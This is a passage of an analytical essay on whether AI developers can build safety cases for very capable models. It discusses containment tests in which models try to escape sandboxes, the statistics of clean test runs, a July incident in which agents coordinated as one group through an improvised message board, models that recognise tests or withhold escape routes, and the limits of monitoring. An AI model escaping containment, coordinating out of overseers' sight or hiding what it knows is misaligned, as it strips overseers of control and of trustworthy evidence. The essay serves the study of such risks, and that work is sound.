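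Even a well-supported claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability applies only to that model, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, and the developer is usually trying to make the next model more able. By August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A developer could not argue that a superintelligence is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities.

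The developer must then show that something will stop the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains its most advanced models behind several barriers, with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents that should be off limits. These are real tests of containment, and anyone can understand what a failure would look like.

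These tests provide weak evidence of safety when many agents are running. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, 300 independent attempts without an escape show that the chance of escape per attempt is below about 1%. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents all tried to escape, a 1% chance each would mean about 200 escapes. Showing that the expected number is below one would take about 60,000 clean attempts, as varied and determined as the real ones. If the models doing the testing are misaligned, they may also have a reason not to report the best escape route.

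The developer also has to decide what counts as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then assure the system's safety under stated conditions. Too small a boundary leaves out risks that the designer is responsible for. This fits the July incident, in which the testers had planned for thousands of separate agents and got one large group. Long argues that applying the usual methods to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave.

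A stronger system needs stronger barriers, and at some point the people building them can no longer think of everything the system might try. They then have to rely on the argument that the system can be trusted. Alignment tests like those that caught GPT-6.1 Astra provide some of the evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI also ran smaller training runs to collect evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run on 28 August. But to conclude from good behaviour in tests that a model will behave well when it has the power not to, developers need a theory of what training puts into a model and how that changes as the model grows. There is no accepted theory of this kind, and evidence for one is harder to collect when a model recognises the tests.

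OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes during research. Once employees or customers use a model, the developer has to loosen those restrictions, because the model needs access to the internet, their files and their software to be useful. OpenAI says alignment and other controls then become increasingly important. A developer therefore has to rely more on the argument that the model is aligned, which has the weakest support, just as the model gets more opportunities to do harm. Monitoring can make up for some of this, provided the model's reasoning stays readable and a person can step in before the harm is done.

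### Is this enough to carry on?

OpenAI resumed training after each pause, and says that its new requirements slow releases but give it greater confidence to move forward safely. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. These judgements could well be right. A safety case covers a particular system in a particular use, and a model may be safe enough for office work because it still can't do anything catastrophic, or because people would notice misbehaviour in time. Low-risk judgements about such models, however many there are, therefore don't show that a superintelligence would be low-risk.

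thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would leave the company "miles ahead" of current practice if it carried them out in full. But he doesn't think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about the habit of listing known risks and dealing with each in turn. He would also count a model's attempt to do something harmful as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems a sensible change, since under the opposite rule a developer with good barriers would record very few warnings.

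MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* takes the objection to lists further. A developer can list every worrying scenario it thinks of, with early signs to watch for, but the list will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal, because an AI that surpasses people may do things they couldn't have expected. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of their work and halt if the risk exceeds the benefits. This is the right question, but for a superintelligence there is very little from which to calculate an answer, as with the other figures people quote for extinction. A long improvised message board was perhaps not on OpenAI's list in April, but by September it was an obvious thing to check for, so a list can miss a behaviour and later be extended to cover it.

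thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches and then resigned. Robinson says that the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that rules won't fix this without a change of culture, though according to thezvi he isn't particularly worried about extinction. His complaint matters for safety cases because the company that writes one usually wants to conclude that its system is safe. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June already had an alarm, so a better safety case would have helped only if it had led them to stop the run.

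Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit, and society could raise the limits as confidence in the safeguards grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand.

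Such a limit would let companies rely on the argument from inability a little longer, by holding back the growth in ability that eventually makes it fail. It requires a way to measure ability, and OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely continuations to choose from, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code. For the first limit, OpenAI wants companies to show mainly that they can still monitor their models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.
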